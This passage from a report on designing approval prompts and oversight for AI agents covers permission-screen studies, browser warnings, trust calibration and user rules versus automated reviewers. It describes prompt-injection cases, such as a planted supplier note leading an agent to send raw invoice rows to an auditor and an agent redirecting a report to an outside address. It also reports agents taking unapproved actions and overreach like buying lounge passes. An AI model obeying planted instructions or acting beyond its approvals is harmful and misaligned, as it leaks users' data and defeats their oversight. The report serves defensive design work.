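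Many of those who looked did not understand what they read. Survey participants answered three questions each about what particular permissions allow, and only 8 of 302 (3%) got all three right. People who said they had looked at permissions answered 30.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 18.6% for everyone else. Combining attention and understanding gives a rough estimate of how often the screen informed anyone:

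**17.5% × 30.3% ≈ 5.3%**

Even if every user had looked, and had understood as much as those who did look, the result would have been only about 30%. This probably understates what people understood, because the scoring counted partly correct answers as wrong.

The layout caused some of the mistakes. Android printed a general category in large type and the actual permission in small type below it. Under the heading "Services that cost you money", the small line read "Directly call phone numbers". About 35% of respondents correctly said that the app could place calls, but 32% thought it could charge purchases to their credit card. The screen also left out some of what apps could do, so even careful readers could not learn it there. For example, any app could view and change the phone's photos, but the screen didn't list this because it required no permission. The researchers discovered this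 only after writing the quiz.

### What browser warnings show about design

People heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how users responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. The table gives the share that users dismissed to continue to the website.

| Warning about | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
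| Phishing (a fake site that collects passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| A faulty security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Warnings about malicious software and phishing were almost never false alarms, so users had more reason to heed them than certificate warnings. But this doesn't explain why Chrome users dismissed certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users.

Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning and Chrome only one, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks explain why Chrome users continued more often. Chrome users also continued more often past malware warnings, where Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one. And 84% of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on a certificate warning also made the third. A designer should therefore not expect an added "Are you sure?" dialog to stop many users.

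The warnings also looked different. Firefox's had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. But part of the gap had other causes. Chrome blocked some important sites outright when their certificates were faulty, so its figures left out cases where users would probably have been careful. The researchers estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered exceptions, so it didn't repeat a warning that the user had already dismissed for a site. Someone who avoided one faulty site and visited another nine times would have dismissed 90% of the warnings in Chrome and 50% in Firefox. The study shows that people heed some warnings far more than others, but not that design explains the whole difference.

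Browser certificate warnings offer a clue about where to put the important information. Chrome stated the specific fault in the main warning, and the share of users who continued ranged from 57% for an expired certificate to 82% for one from an unknown issuer. By default, Firefox showed the fault only in its final dialog, where between 80% and 88% of users confirmed for each of the four most common faults. Most people who got that far had probably already decided. An approval prompt should therefore show the recipient or the amount straight away, not behind a "details" link.

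### Showing effects instead of commands

Coding agents usually ask the user to approve a command, but the user needs to know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge, such as a request to run `python3 setup.py`. Some reports belong to both groups.

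These counts don't show that inattention matters more than missing information. Someone who has switched on automatic approval never sees a prompt, so nobody can tell whether its wording would have helped. The paper also argues that the two problems are connected, since people who face many prompts they can't judge are more likely to turn prompts off. The reports also can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely publish accounts of prompts that worked.

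Describing an action's effect can be shorter and clearer than showing the code. For example, when a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file, the prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. The script's only effect was to change one word in one file. The same prompt offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which can edit any file the user has access to.

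Software often can't determine a command's effects without running it. YoloFS, the prototype described in the paper, lets the command run but holds its changes to files in a separate area. The user later sees which files the agent added, changed or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes. YoloFS interrupts the agent only for access that nobody could undo, such as reading a private key, and its prompt names the file. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions with the user than the ordinary setup and had the same success rate.

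Holding changes back works for files but not for messages. Nobody can recall a report once `send_report` has delivered it to a stranger, so the prompt has to describe the effect beforehand.

### When a permitted step completes a forbidden task

Even an exact description of the next action may not be enough. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

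The user allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Sending the file is forbidden only because of what the agent put into it several steps earlier. A user who sees only the final request cannot know this.

To find out what would help, the researchers divided 80 unpaid volunteers equally among four versions of an approval prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The plain prompt had a short description of the action. The next version added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The log version also included the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in chronological order.

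The fourth version, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them for the reader. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It didn't label this a violation, so the reader still had to compare it with the instruction "summary totals only".

| Version | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
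|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence assembled | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and it is less certain that assembling the information helped. People with the ledger approved 29 of 120 harmful requests, and people with the log approved 39. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Assembling the facts may therefore have made no difference to safety, though it seemed to save about five seconds per decision compared with the log.

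People with the ledger also refused more of the harmless requests, so they may simply have been more suspicious. The formulas for sensitivity and criterion that researchers use for rare targets can separate suspicion from better judgement. For the pooled results, they give a sensitivity of about 1.26 with the plain prompt and 1.77 with the ledger. The plain-prompt group caught 45% of the harmful requests, and the ledger group caught 76%. If the ledger group had refused only as many harmless requests as the plain-prompt group, it would have caught about 65% of the harmful ones. By this rough estimate, about two thirds of the gain came from telling the requests apart better, and the rest from a greater readiness to refuse.

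The rarer harmful requests are, the more unnecessary refusals and time it takes to stop each one. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful and the rates in the table still apply. Over 10,000 requests, users with the ledger would stop about 31 more harmful actions than users with the plain prompt, but they would also refuse about 580 more harmless requests and spend roughly 47 more hours deciding. That is about 19 unnecessary refusals and an hour and a half of work for each extra harmful action stopped, which could be worthwhile before sending out customer records but not before renaming a file. In practice, the gain would probably be smaller, because people who rarely see a harmful request are more likely to miss it.

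The ledger didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the ledger or the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for such cases, and that a small diagram of how the file came about might work better.

A summary can also be wrong. The participants saw correct summaries, but a real product would need software to produce them. The researchers built a monitor that records which files and data each new file came from. In a separate test, it identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and flagged the other six as lacking enough evidence to judge. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it found 69 with the record of where files came from and 48 without it. If the monitor misses something, a clear and confident summary could make the user less likely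 to look for it. The ledger therefore links each statement to the recorded events behind it and marks where evidence is missing.

### Approving a plan or each step

Another way to give users the wider picture is to ask them to approve a plan before the agent starts work. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but 3% of individual requests, which might seem to favour this approach.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one plan can lead to many requests. If a task produces 20 requests and the user has a 3% chance of refusing each one, the chance of at least one refusal during the task is

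**1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%**

which is higher than the rejection rate for plans. Refusals probably cluster in certain tasks, so the real figure may be lower. Still, a user who rarely refuses a single step may object at some point in a large share of tasks.

To find out whether reviewing plans is safer than reviewing individual steps, a study would have to put the same harmful actions in both and compare how often people catch them.

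A plan can also look fine because the problem hasn't arisen yet. In the invoice example, the plan might be to read the invoices, calculate the totals and send them to the auditor. The user would be right to approve it, and the agent would go wrong only later, when it reads the supplier's note.

But plans are useful for settling what the user wants. A user can more easily say "totals only" at the start than work out from a file name that the agent has broken that restriction. The host application could save the restriction with the approved plan and show its wording again when the agent is about to send something. The user would then approve the plan once and be prompted again only before steps with serious consequences.

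### Prompts that need more than a click

After a user enters their password, some sign-in systems send a notification to their phone asking them to approve the login. Someone with a stolen password can trigger the same notification. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that in Microsoft's studies, about 1% of users accepted a simple request of this kind on the first try. Attackers may also send hundreds of requests until the user accepts one by mistake or to make them stop. Some systems therefore require information from another screen before a user can approve a request.

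With number matching, the login screen displays a number that the user has to type into the phone app. A person who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve the request by reflex. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, recommends number matching as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet adopt sign-in methods that resist phishing. ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* reports that Microsoft has since made it mandatory for approval notifications in its Authenticator app.

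Asking people only to compare two codes works much less well. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025), in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, had 65 people carry out 24 logins each. The login screen and the phone each displayed a code, and participants were supposed to approve the login only if the codes matched. They approved over 95% of the genuine logins but refused only about half of the fraudulent ones. They took about eight seconds on both kinds, and using six characters instead of four made no significant difference. Even so, 72% chose one of the top two ratings for confidence in the system's security. The researchers suggest making users enter or select the code, because people can skip a comparison and still press "approve".

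Prakash, Chua and colleagues (2021), in *Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in “Just Tap” Push-based Authentication*, studied what happens when an attacker logs in at the same moment as the user. In a simulation with 75 pairs of users and attackers, only 5% of people raised doubts about the extra notification. The researchers designed prompts in which the user has to copy something from the login screen, such as by dragging a key in one of eight directions. If the service picks the direction at random, a user who mistakes the attacker's notification for their own will match the attacker's direction only one time in eight. With a two-digit number, the chance falls to about one in 100. In a test with 40 people, several of these designs were about as easy to use as a single tap, but the test didn't measure how many attacks they would stop in practice.

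Number matching protects a login because the number appears on the attacker's screen, which the user can't see. It wouldn't protect the user of `send_report` in the same way, because the agent's request comes from the user's own computer, where the number would be visible too. Typing the number would prove that the user was there, but not that they had noticed the new recipient.

A better adaptation would make the user supply the fact that matters. Before showing the address the agent chose, the host application could ask "Who should receive this report?" and block the call if the user's answer differed from that address. A user who chose the team address out of habit would stop the report from going to a stranger. But the same habit would also block a legitimate new recipient until the user corrected the answer. Nobody appears to have tested this on agents. Answering the question often would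 be tiresome, so this approach suits only rare and serious actions.

### The `send_report` prompt before and after

Suppose the user has asked for the weekly figures to go to the team, but a planted instruction has led the agent to enter an outside address in the new destination field. A typical prompt might look like this:

> Allow `send_report`?
>
> [Yes] [Yes, and don't ask again] [No]

The user has seen this tool many times and has no reason to refuse. A better prompt would include what the user asked for, what is about to happen and how the two differ:

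> **Send this report outside your organisation?**
>
> You asked: "Send the weekly figures to the team."
>
> This report would go to: `reports@example.net`. You have never sent a report to this address.
>
> It contains: this week's sales figures and 42 customer names. [View report]
>
> The address comes from: a message the agent read at 10:42. [View message]
>
> You can't undo this after sending.
>
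> [Send to the team instead] [Send to this address once] [Don't send]

The heading contains the most important fact, so a user who reads only one line sees it. The instruction appears in the user's own words. The host application takes the address and contents from the call itself, and it must send exactly what it has displayed. The prompt leaves out any explanation from the agent, which might repeat the argument in the planted message.

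The new prompt doesn't offer a standing approval, because the user has no experience with this recipient. The first button does what the user originally asked, so even a hasty click on it is safe. If the user clicks it, the host application removes the destination field from the call and the report goes to the team as before.

The line about the source of the address is the hardest to produce, since the host application has to record where the agent found the address. If the application has no record of the source, the line should read "Source unknown". A guess such as "from your contacts" would be worse than leaving the line out, because it would give the user a reason to trust the address.

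## Keeping users' trust in step with the system's reliability

Even a well-written approval prompt protects only users who read it, and how closely they read depends partly on how much they trust the system. Users who trust an agent more than its reliability warrants will approve requests without much thought, while those who trust it too little will refuse useful work or stop using it. Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches the system's reliability. Designers can influence users' trust indirectly because they control much of the evidence it is based on.

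### Too much trust, too little trust and trust that is too general

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor the automation poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped. False alarms commonly cause disuse, and they often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is.

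An approval step can cause both problems at once. A long series of prompts about harmless actions leads people to neglect the prompts, which are a kind of alarm, and to overestimate the agent.

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, and it doesn't always match trust. For example, a user with a deadline may approve a request from an agent they distrust. Lee and See describe harm from both too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship was off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

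Lee and See distinguish several ways in which trust can fail to match a system's capability:

| Property of trust | What it means | How it could fail with `send_report` |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The level of trust matches the system's capability | The user trusts the tool more than it deserves |
| Resolution | Differences in capability produce similar differences in trust | The user trusts a tool that fails once in 20 reports almost as much as one that fails once in 2,000 |
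| Functional specificity | Trust differs between functions and modes | An agent that reads figures correctly gains the user's trust to send them |
| Temporal specificity | Trust follows changes over time and between situations | The user's trust stays the same after the update that adds a destination field |

People who tend to trust automation don't necessarily miss more of its failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh and colleagues in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, while the others detected 18.7%. One possible explanation is that trusting people adjust better to what a system can and can't do. Designers should therefore help users notice differences in reliability rather than try to make them suspicious of everything.

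### Why experience doesn't remove complacency

Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, which can lead people to miss a problem the system didn't flag or follow the system when it is wrong. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on both and found that experts were susceptible as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

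In their explanation, complacency appears when people have several things to do and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Expertise helps someone recognise a fault when they look at it, but they first have to decide to look. A busy expert has as much reason as a beginner not to check a reliable system, and may have seen it succeed far more often.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Even so, participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that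 the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Employers who want good oversight should therefore choose people who know the work over people who have used agents a lot, and should expect even skilled people to miss many errors.

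### A clean record belongs to the old version

An update can break calibration without giving the user any sign. Suppose a user has watched an agent carry out 50 actions without a failure. If they started with no idea of its failure rate and considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior), then after *n* actions with *f* failures they should expect a failure rate of

**(*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2)**

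With no failures in 50 actions, that is 1/52, or about 1.9%. Now the agent receives an update. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the new version fails 20% of the time, and otherwise it is as reliable as the old one. The expected failure rate becomes

**0.9 × 1.9% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 3.7%**

The expected rate has almost doubled, but the user has seen nothing new. The 50 successes are evidence about the old version and apply to the new one only if it behaves the same way. The weekly `send_report` takes nearly a year to reach 50 actions, and the user could easily mistake that experience for evidence about the current version.

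After ten more actions without a failure, the expected failure rate falls back to about 1.9%, because a version that fails 20% of the time has only an 11% chance of completing all ten. A version that fails 2% of the time, however, would complete them 82% of the time. A short trial period after an update therefore protects against frequent failures but not rare ones. It also gives little protection against a hostile version that behaves well until it has access to something worth stealing.

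The user's record may also look better than it should because "no failures" really means "no failures that I noticed". If the user notices only 40% of failures, which is close to the share of silent defects that people fixed in the programming experiment, the expected rate after 50 apparently clean actions is

**1 / (52 × 0.4) ≈ 4.8%**

This is higher than the estimate after the risky update, and the agent hasn't changed at all.

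### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users give agents more freedom but also interrupt them more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

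These figures could mean that users grow complacent and stop checking individual actions after seeing many successes. They could also mean that users switch from approving each action, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong. Anthropic favours the second explanation and takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Interruptions nearly doubled, but experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

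The change of method could account for the entire rise. Suppose that users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they let the agent run, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. With automatic approval in 20% of sessions, the overall rate would be

**0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%**

and with automatic approval in 40% of sessions it would be

**0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%**

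Users' attentiveness would not have changed in either mode. But Anthropic doesn't report the two modes separately, so outsiders can't tell whether the real rates are close to these.

Users' reasons for interrupting only modestly support the interpretation that they were monitoring the agent. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which may include stopping a harmful action. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to sort the interruptions into these groups.

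Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time steered new users towards approving each action. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the start from those who gave up after ten. The number of interventions also depends on how well the agent works. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

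To tell complacency from monitoring, researchers would need to measure the share of harmful actions that users stop before they take effect, in the same people and on comparable tasks, as those people gain experience. If users are monitoring well, this share should hold steady or rise, and they should interrupt mostly in turns where the agent makes a mistake. If they are becoming complacent, the share should fall, even if they interrupt more often because the agent is slow. Anthropic's study does not include these figures.

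Some actions need approval even when users monitor the agent attentively. Half of all turns end within about 45 seconds, and an agent can send a file in a single turn. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its public API were irreversible. A product with a similar mix could ask users to approve irreversible actions and let them monitor the rest.

### What practitioners weigh

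The software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed already trust agents more with some actions than with others. The questions about permissions went to 107 of the 115 respondents:

| Request or circumstance | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Agent works in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access has clear limits | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
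| Respondent trusts the tool or its vendor | More likely to grant | 57.0% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Request doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Full administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |

These answers show what Lee and See call functional specificity. Practitioners also consider whether they could undo an action. One interviewee was cautious about letting an agent delete anything and relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes.

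How carefully they check also depends on the situation. About 77% check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% look harder at unexpected requests. But about a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% watch an agent less closely after it has worked reliably several times. Time pressure can also lead people to skip review altogether. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some code said they tested whether it worked and shipped it without reading any of it.

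These habits work badly when an approved tool changes, because the updated `send_report` still has a familiar name, a good record and a place in the user's weekly routine.

The survey may also overstate how careful people are, because respondents volunteered and described their own behaviour. Around 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. Anthropic's testers, whose behaviour the company could observe, approved most of the dangerous commands.

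### Showing a separate record for each kind of action

A host application could help users decide how far to trust the agent with each kind of action by showing its record for each kind separately. Suppose that 45 of the 50 clean actions were file edits and five were messages. By the same formula, the expected failure rate is 1/47, or about 2%, for edits, but 1/7, or about 14%, for messages. The user has no evidence about payments. A single label reading "50 successful actions" would hide these differences. The 14% is high mainly because the formula assumes no prior knowledge of the failure rate, but five messages are indeed little evidence of reliability.

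No experiment discussed here tested such a display with agents, but Dissanayake and colleagues offer indirect evidence. After three tasks, they showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) before this feedback and 18 of 35 (51%) after it. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but the checks they made were more often relevant to the task. Their average confidence barely changed. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement.

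The results that participants saw came from the researchers' tests, not from the participants' own impressions. A host application should likewise count an action as successful only if something independent confirms it, such as a later test or the recipient's reply. If it counts every action that the user approved or didn't complain about, the display will show errors the user missed as successes.

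### Starting a new record after an update

The record should also restart when the tool or the model changes. Old results can stay visible under the old version number, so the user can see how much of the evidence comes from the current version. This works only for changes the host application can detect.

Notifying users that a tool has changed is probably not enough. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a single success can restore misplaced trust. The evidence is weak, however, because the second figure comes from only six people and participants overall did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

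If the effect is real, a notice would stop working long before the ten clean actions needed in the earlier calculation, so the host application should keep the stricter setting in place itself. It could, for example, suspend the standing approval for irreversible actions until the new version has completed ten of them without a fault. For a tool that only reads data, it could restart the record without prompting the user. Ten is a starting point, and a tool that can do serious damage needs a longer trial or a test outside live use.

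### Making checks cheaper

People may also rely too much on an agent because checking its work takes too long. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. Better displays could make careful checking quick enough to be practical.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a technology company each judged eight finished tasks, half of which the agent had done incorrectly. For four tasks, they used the ordinary display, a long list of the agent's steps with screenshots. For the other four, the display also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each one to the relevant evidence.

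| | Ordinary display | Requirements and assumptions added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong result | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is even less useful for safety than it looks, because the new display didn't help people find more errors. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display, and that the only difference was that they also rejected two correct results with the ordinary display. The new display may have helped people find errors faster, but it left them more confident about the ones they missed. With twelve participants, all of these effects are imprecise.

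Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks next to completed requirements encouraged false confidence. They wrote the labels by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display still showed a check mark. An approval prompt can avoid this by showing evidence the user can check, such as the recipient's actual address, instead of "Recipient verified ✓", which the user has to take on trust.

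Live supervision also has drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants encountered manipulative website designs, such as defaults that favour the seller. When supervising an agent, they were less likely to fall for these designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but they were also less aware of the manipulation, had to work harder mentally and felt less in control. The display split their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions.

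It may be better to direct the user to the few choices that matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether automated monitors can find important decisions that an agent made without telling the user, such as filling a gap in the instructions with its own assumption, and locate the evidence. A good monitor could greatly shorten the user's task. But the benchmark measures only the monitors, so it can't show whether users would make better decisions with this help or just feel more confident, as Grunde-McLaughlin's participants did.

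### Asking for a judgement first

Asking people to commit to a judgement before they see the system's answer can counter false confidence. Designs that do this, or that otherwise make people stop and think, are called cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that these designs can reduce overreliance on AI when people make decisions with its advice. Supervising an agent is a different task, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mention cognitive forcing only as an idea for future work.

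The programming experiment suggests that such a question should have the user predict a test's result before running it. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. If the user writes down "zero" before running the test, any other result is hard to overlook.

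Participants made some extra check in 65 of the 71 cases, so a general instruction to check the work would probably have changed little. In 23 cases, they made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise it. Writing down the expected result could have helped with those five, but even if participants had then fixed all five defects, the number fixed would have risen only from 28 to 33 of 71, or 46%. Designers could gain more by first asking users "Which requirement is this most likely to break?", which might lead them to replace a generic check with a relevant one.

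The approval step for `send_report` can use the same kind of forcing question by asking "Who should receive this report?" before it shows the address the agent chose. The question would be most useful for the first report after the update, when the user's experience with the old version is the least reliable guide to how the new one behaves.

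## Dividing decisions between people, standing rules and automated reviewers

Answering "Who should receive this report?" takes the user a few seconds, but an agent may carry out hundreds of actions in a day, so the host application needs other ways to decide whether to allow most of them. Besides asking the user, it can apply a rule that the user set earlier, let a model review the action, or confine the agent so that the action is impossible.

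### What each way does best

Users know things that no software has recorded. If an agent is about to send a report to an unfamiliar address, only the user may know that it belongs to an accountant the company hired yesterday. Asking the user is best for a few serious decisions that depend on such knowledge.

A rule applies the same way every time, however tired the user is and however persuasive a planted instruction may be. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, a rule that forbids an action blocks it in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts. But rules for commands usually match text, and the same action can be written in several ways. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a rule to ask before `git push`, which publishes code, misses the command if an option comes between the two words.

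A model can judge actions that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, because it can compare each one with what the user asked for. It also doesn't get bored after 50 harmless requests.

A sandbox limits which files a program can use and which network addresses it can contact. These limits apply whether or not anyone recognises an action as dangerous. If the agent can't open a network connection, no instruction can make it send data over the network.

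OpenAI's Codex documentation describes separate settings for the sandbox's limits, when the agent must ask for approval, and who or what reviews its requests. This separation is useful because a designer can let a model review some requests without expanding what the agent can access.

### What current agents offer

Michael and Roesner examined whether users can get a good mix of these methods. They reviewed five commercial agents (the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex) and 21 proposed systems. They found three recurring aims in the proposed systems. Twelve reduced the work of setting permissions, eleven defined permissions in a mathematically precise form, and twelve enforced them without relying on a model's judgement. None fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

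The commercial agents usually let users change permissions, but they pushed users towards either constant prompts or a reviewer they could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required.

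Even with the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting switched on, the chatbot created an email draft without asking the user. The browser's log showed the call marked as not requiring approval, a decision apparently made by a model instead of the user. The user could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. In Claude Cowork, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder.

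These observations date from May and June 2026, and the researchers couldn't inspect the products' code. Automated review has since become more common. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that interactive sessions on every plan now start with it, and Anthropic announced in October that it would become the default in most Claude apps. An announced default that users can switch off is better than a hidden reviewer behind a setting called "Ask me", which should always lead to a prompt.

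### When users' rules hand the decision back

Rules written by users might avoid both extremes, since the user decides but only has to do it once. In August 2026, Yan tested this idea on 113 people without software backgrounds, using a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

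Thirty-four people decided on every action themselves. For another 44 people, a model allowed some actions and left the rest for them to decide. The remaining 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Every action asked | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
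|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules gave weak protection because most of them left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreaching actions back to the participants, who approved 133. Only 15 more ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had personally approved about 90% of the overreaching actions that got through.

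The broad categories explain some of this caution about fixed rules. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride that the user had requested. But 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would have blocked nothing useful because every action was overreach. They couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule. When the agent later asked those 23 people whether it could read private messages, 17 agreed, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that decided on every action.

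People who chose "ask" may have been more lenient from the start, since the strictest could choose "never" and avoid the prompts. This could raise the share of prompts approved, but it can't explain the lower overall protection, because the 39.6% already includes everything that "never" rules blocked. Yan's study can't show why people approved so much. They may have felt that choosing "ask" was enough of a precaution. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

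After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between the rules and model-review groups was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rules group, but the earlier, fully randomised sample gave a similar result. The study did not use anyone's real money or messages.

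In the model-review group, the model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but the participants then approved nearly half of them, so the group's 53.9% doesn't measure how well the model recognised overreach. The model also flagged three of the eleven necessary actions. If its objections had been final, all the overreach would have been blocked, but so would three actions the user wanted. Sending a model's objections to a person therefore reduces unnecessary blocks but can undo much of the protection.

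Yan recommends narrower rules based on decisions people have already made. For example, after a user approves the same recipient several times, the host application could suggest a rule that allows that recipient and requires approval for all others. For `send_report`, such a rule would let the routine weekly report go out without a prompt but still prompt the user before sending a report to an unfamiliar recipient.

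Even a firm rule can depend on a model's judgement. To apply "never delete anything", software must identify which tools delete things. Yan built a model-based classifier to do this, and in a separate test it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. A rule that names an exact tool and recipient avoids this problem.

### How Claude Code's automated reviewer decides

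In Claude Code's auto mode, an action goes through these steps:

1. The host application applies the user's rules that forbid an action or require a prompt.
2. It allows tools that can't change anything, edits inside the project folder and actions covered by the user's narrower "allow" rules.
3. A model makes a quick yes-or-no decision about everything else, with instructions to block when in doubt.
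4. If the quick check objects, the model considers the same information again, this time with step-by-step reasoning, and makes the final decision.
5. The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over.
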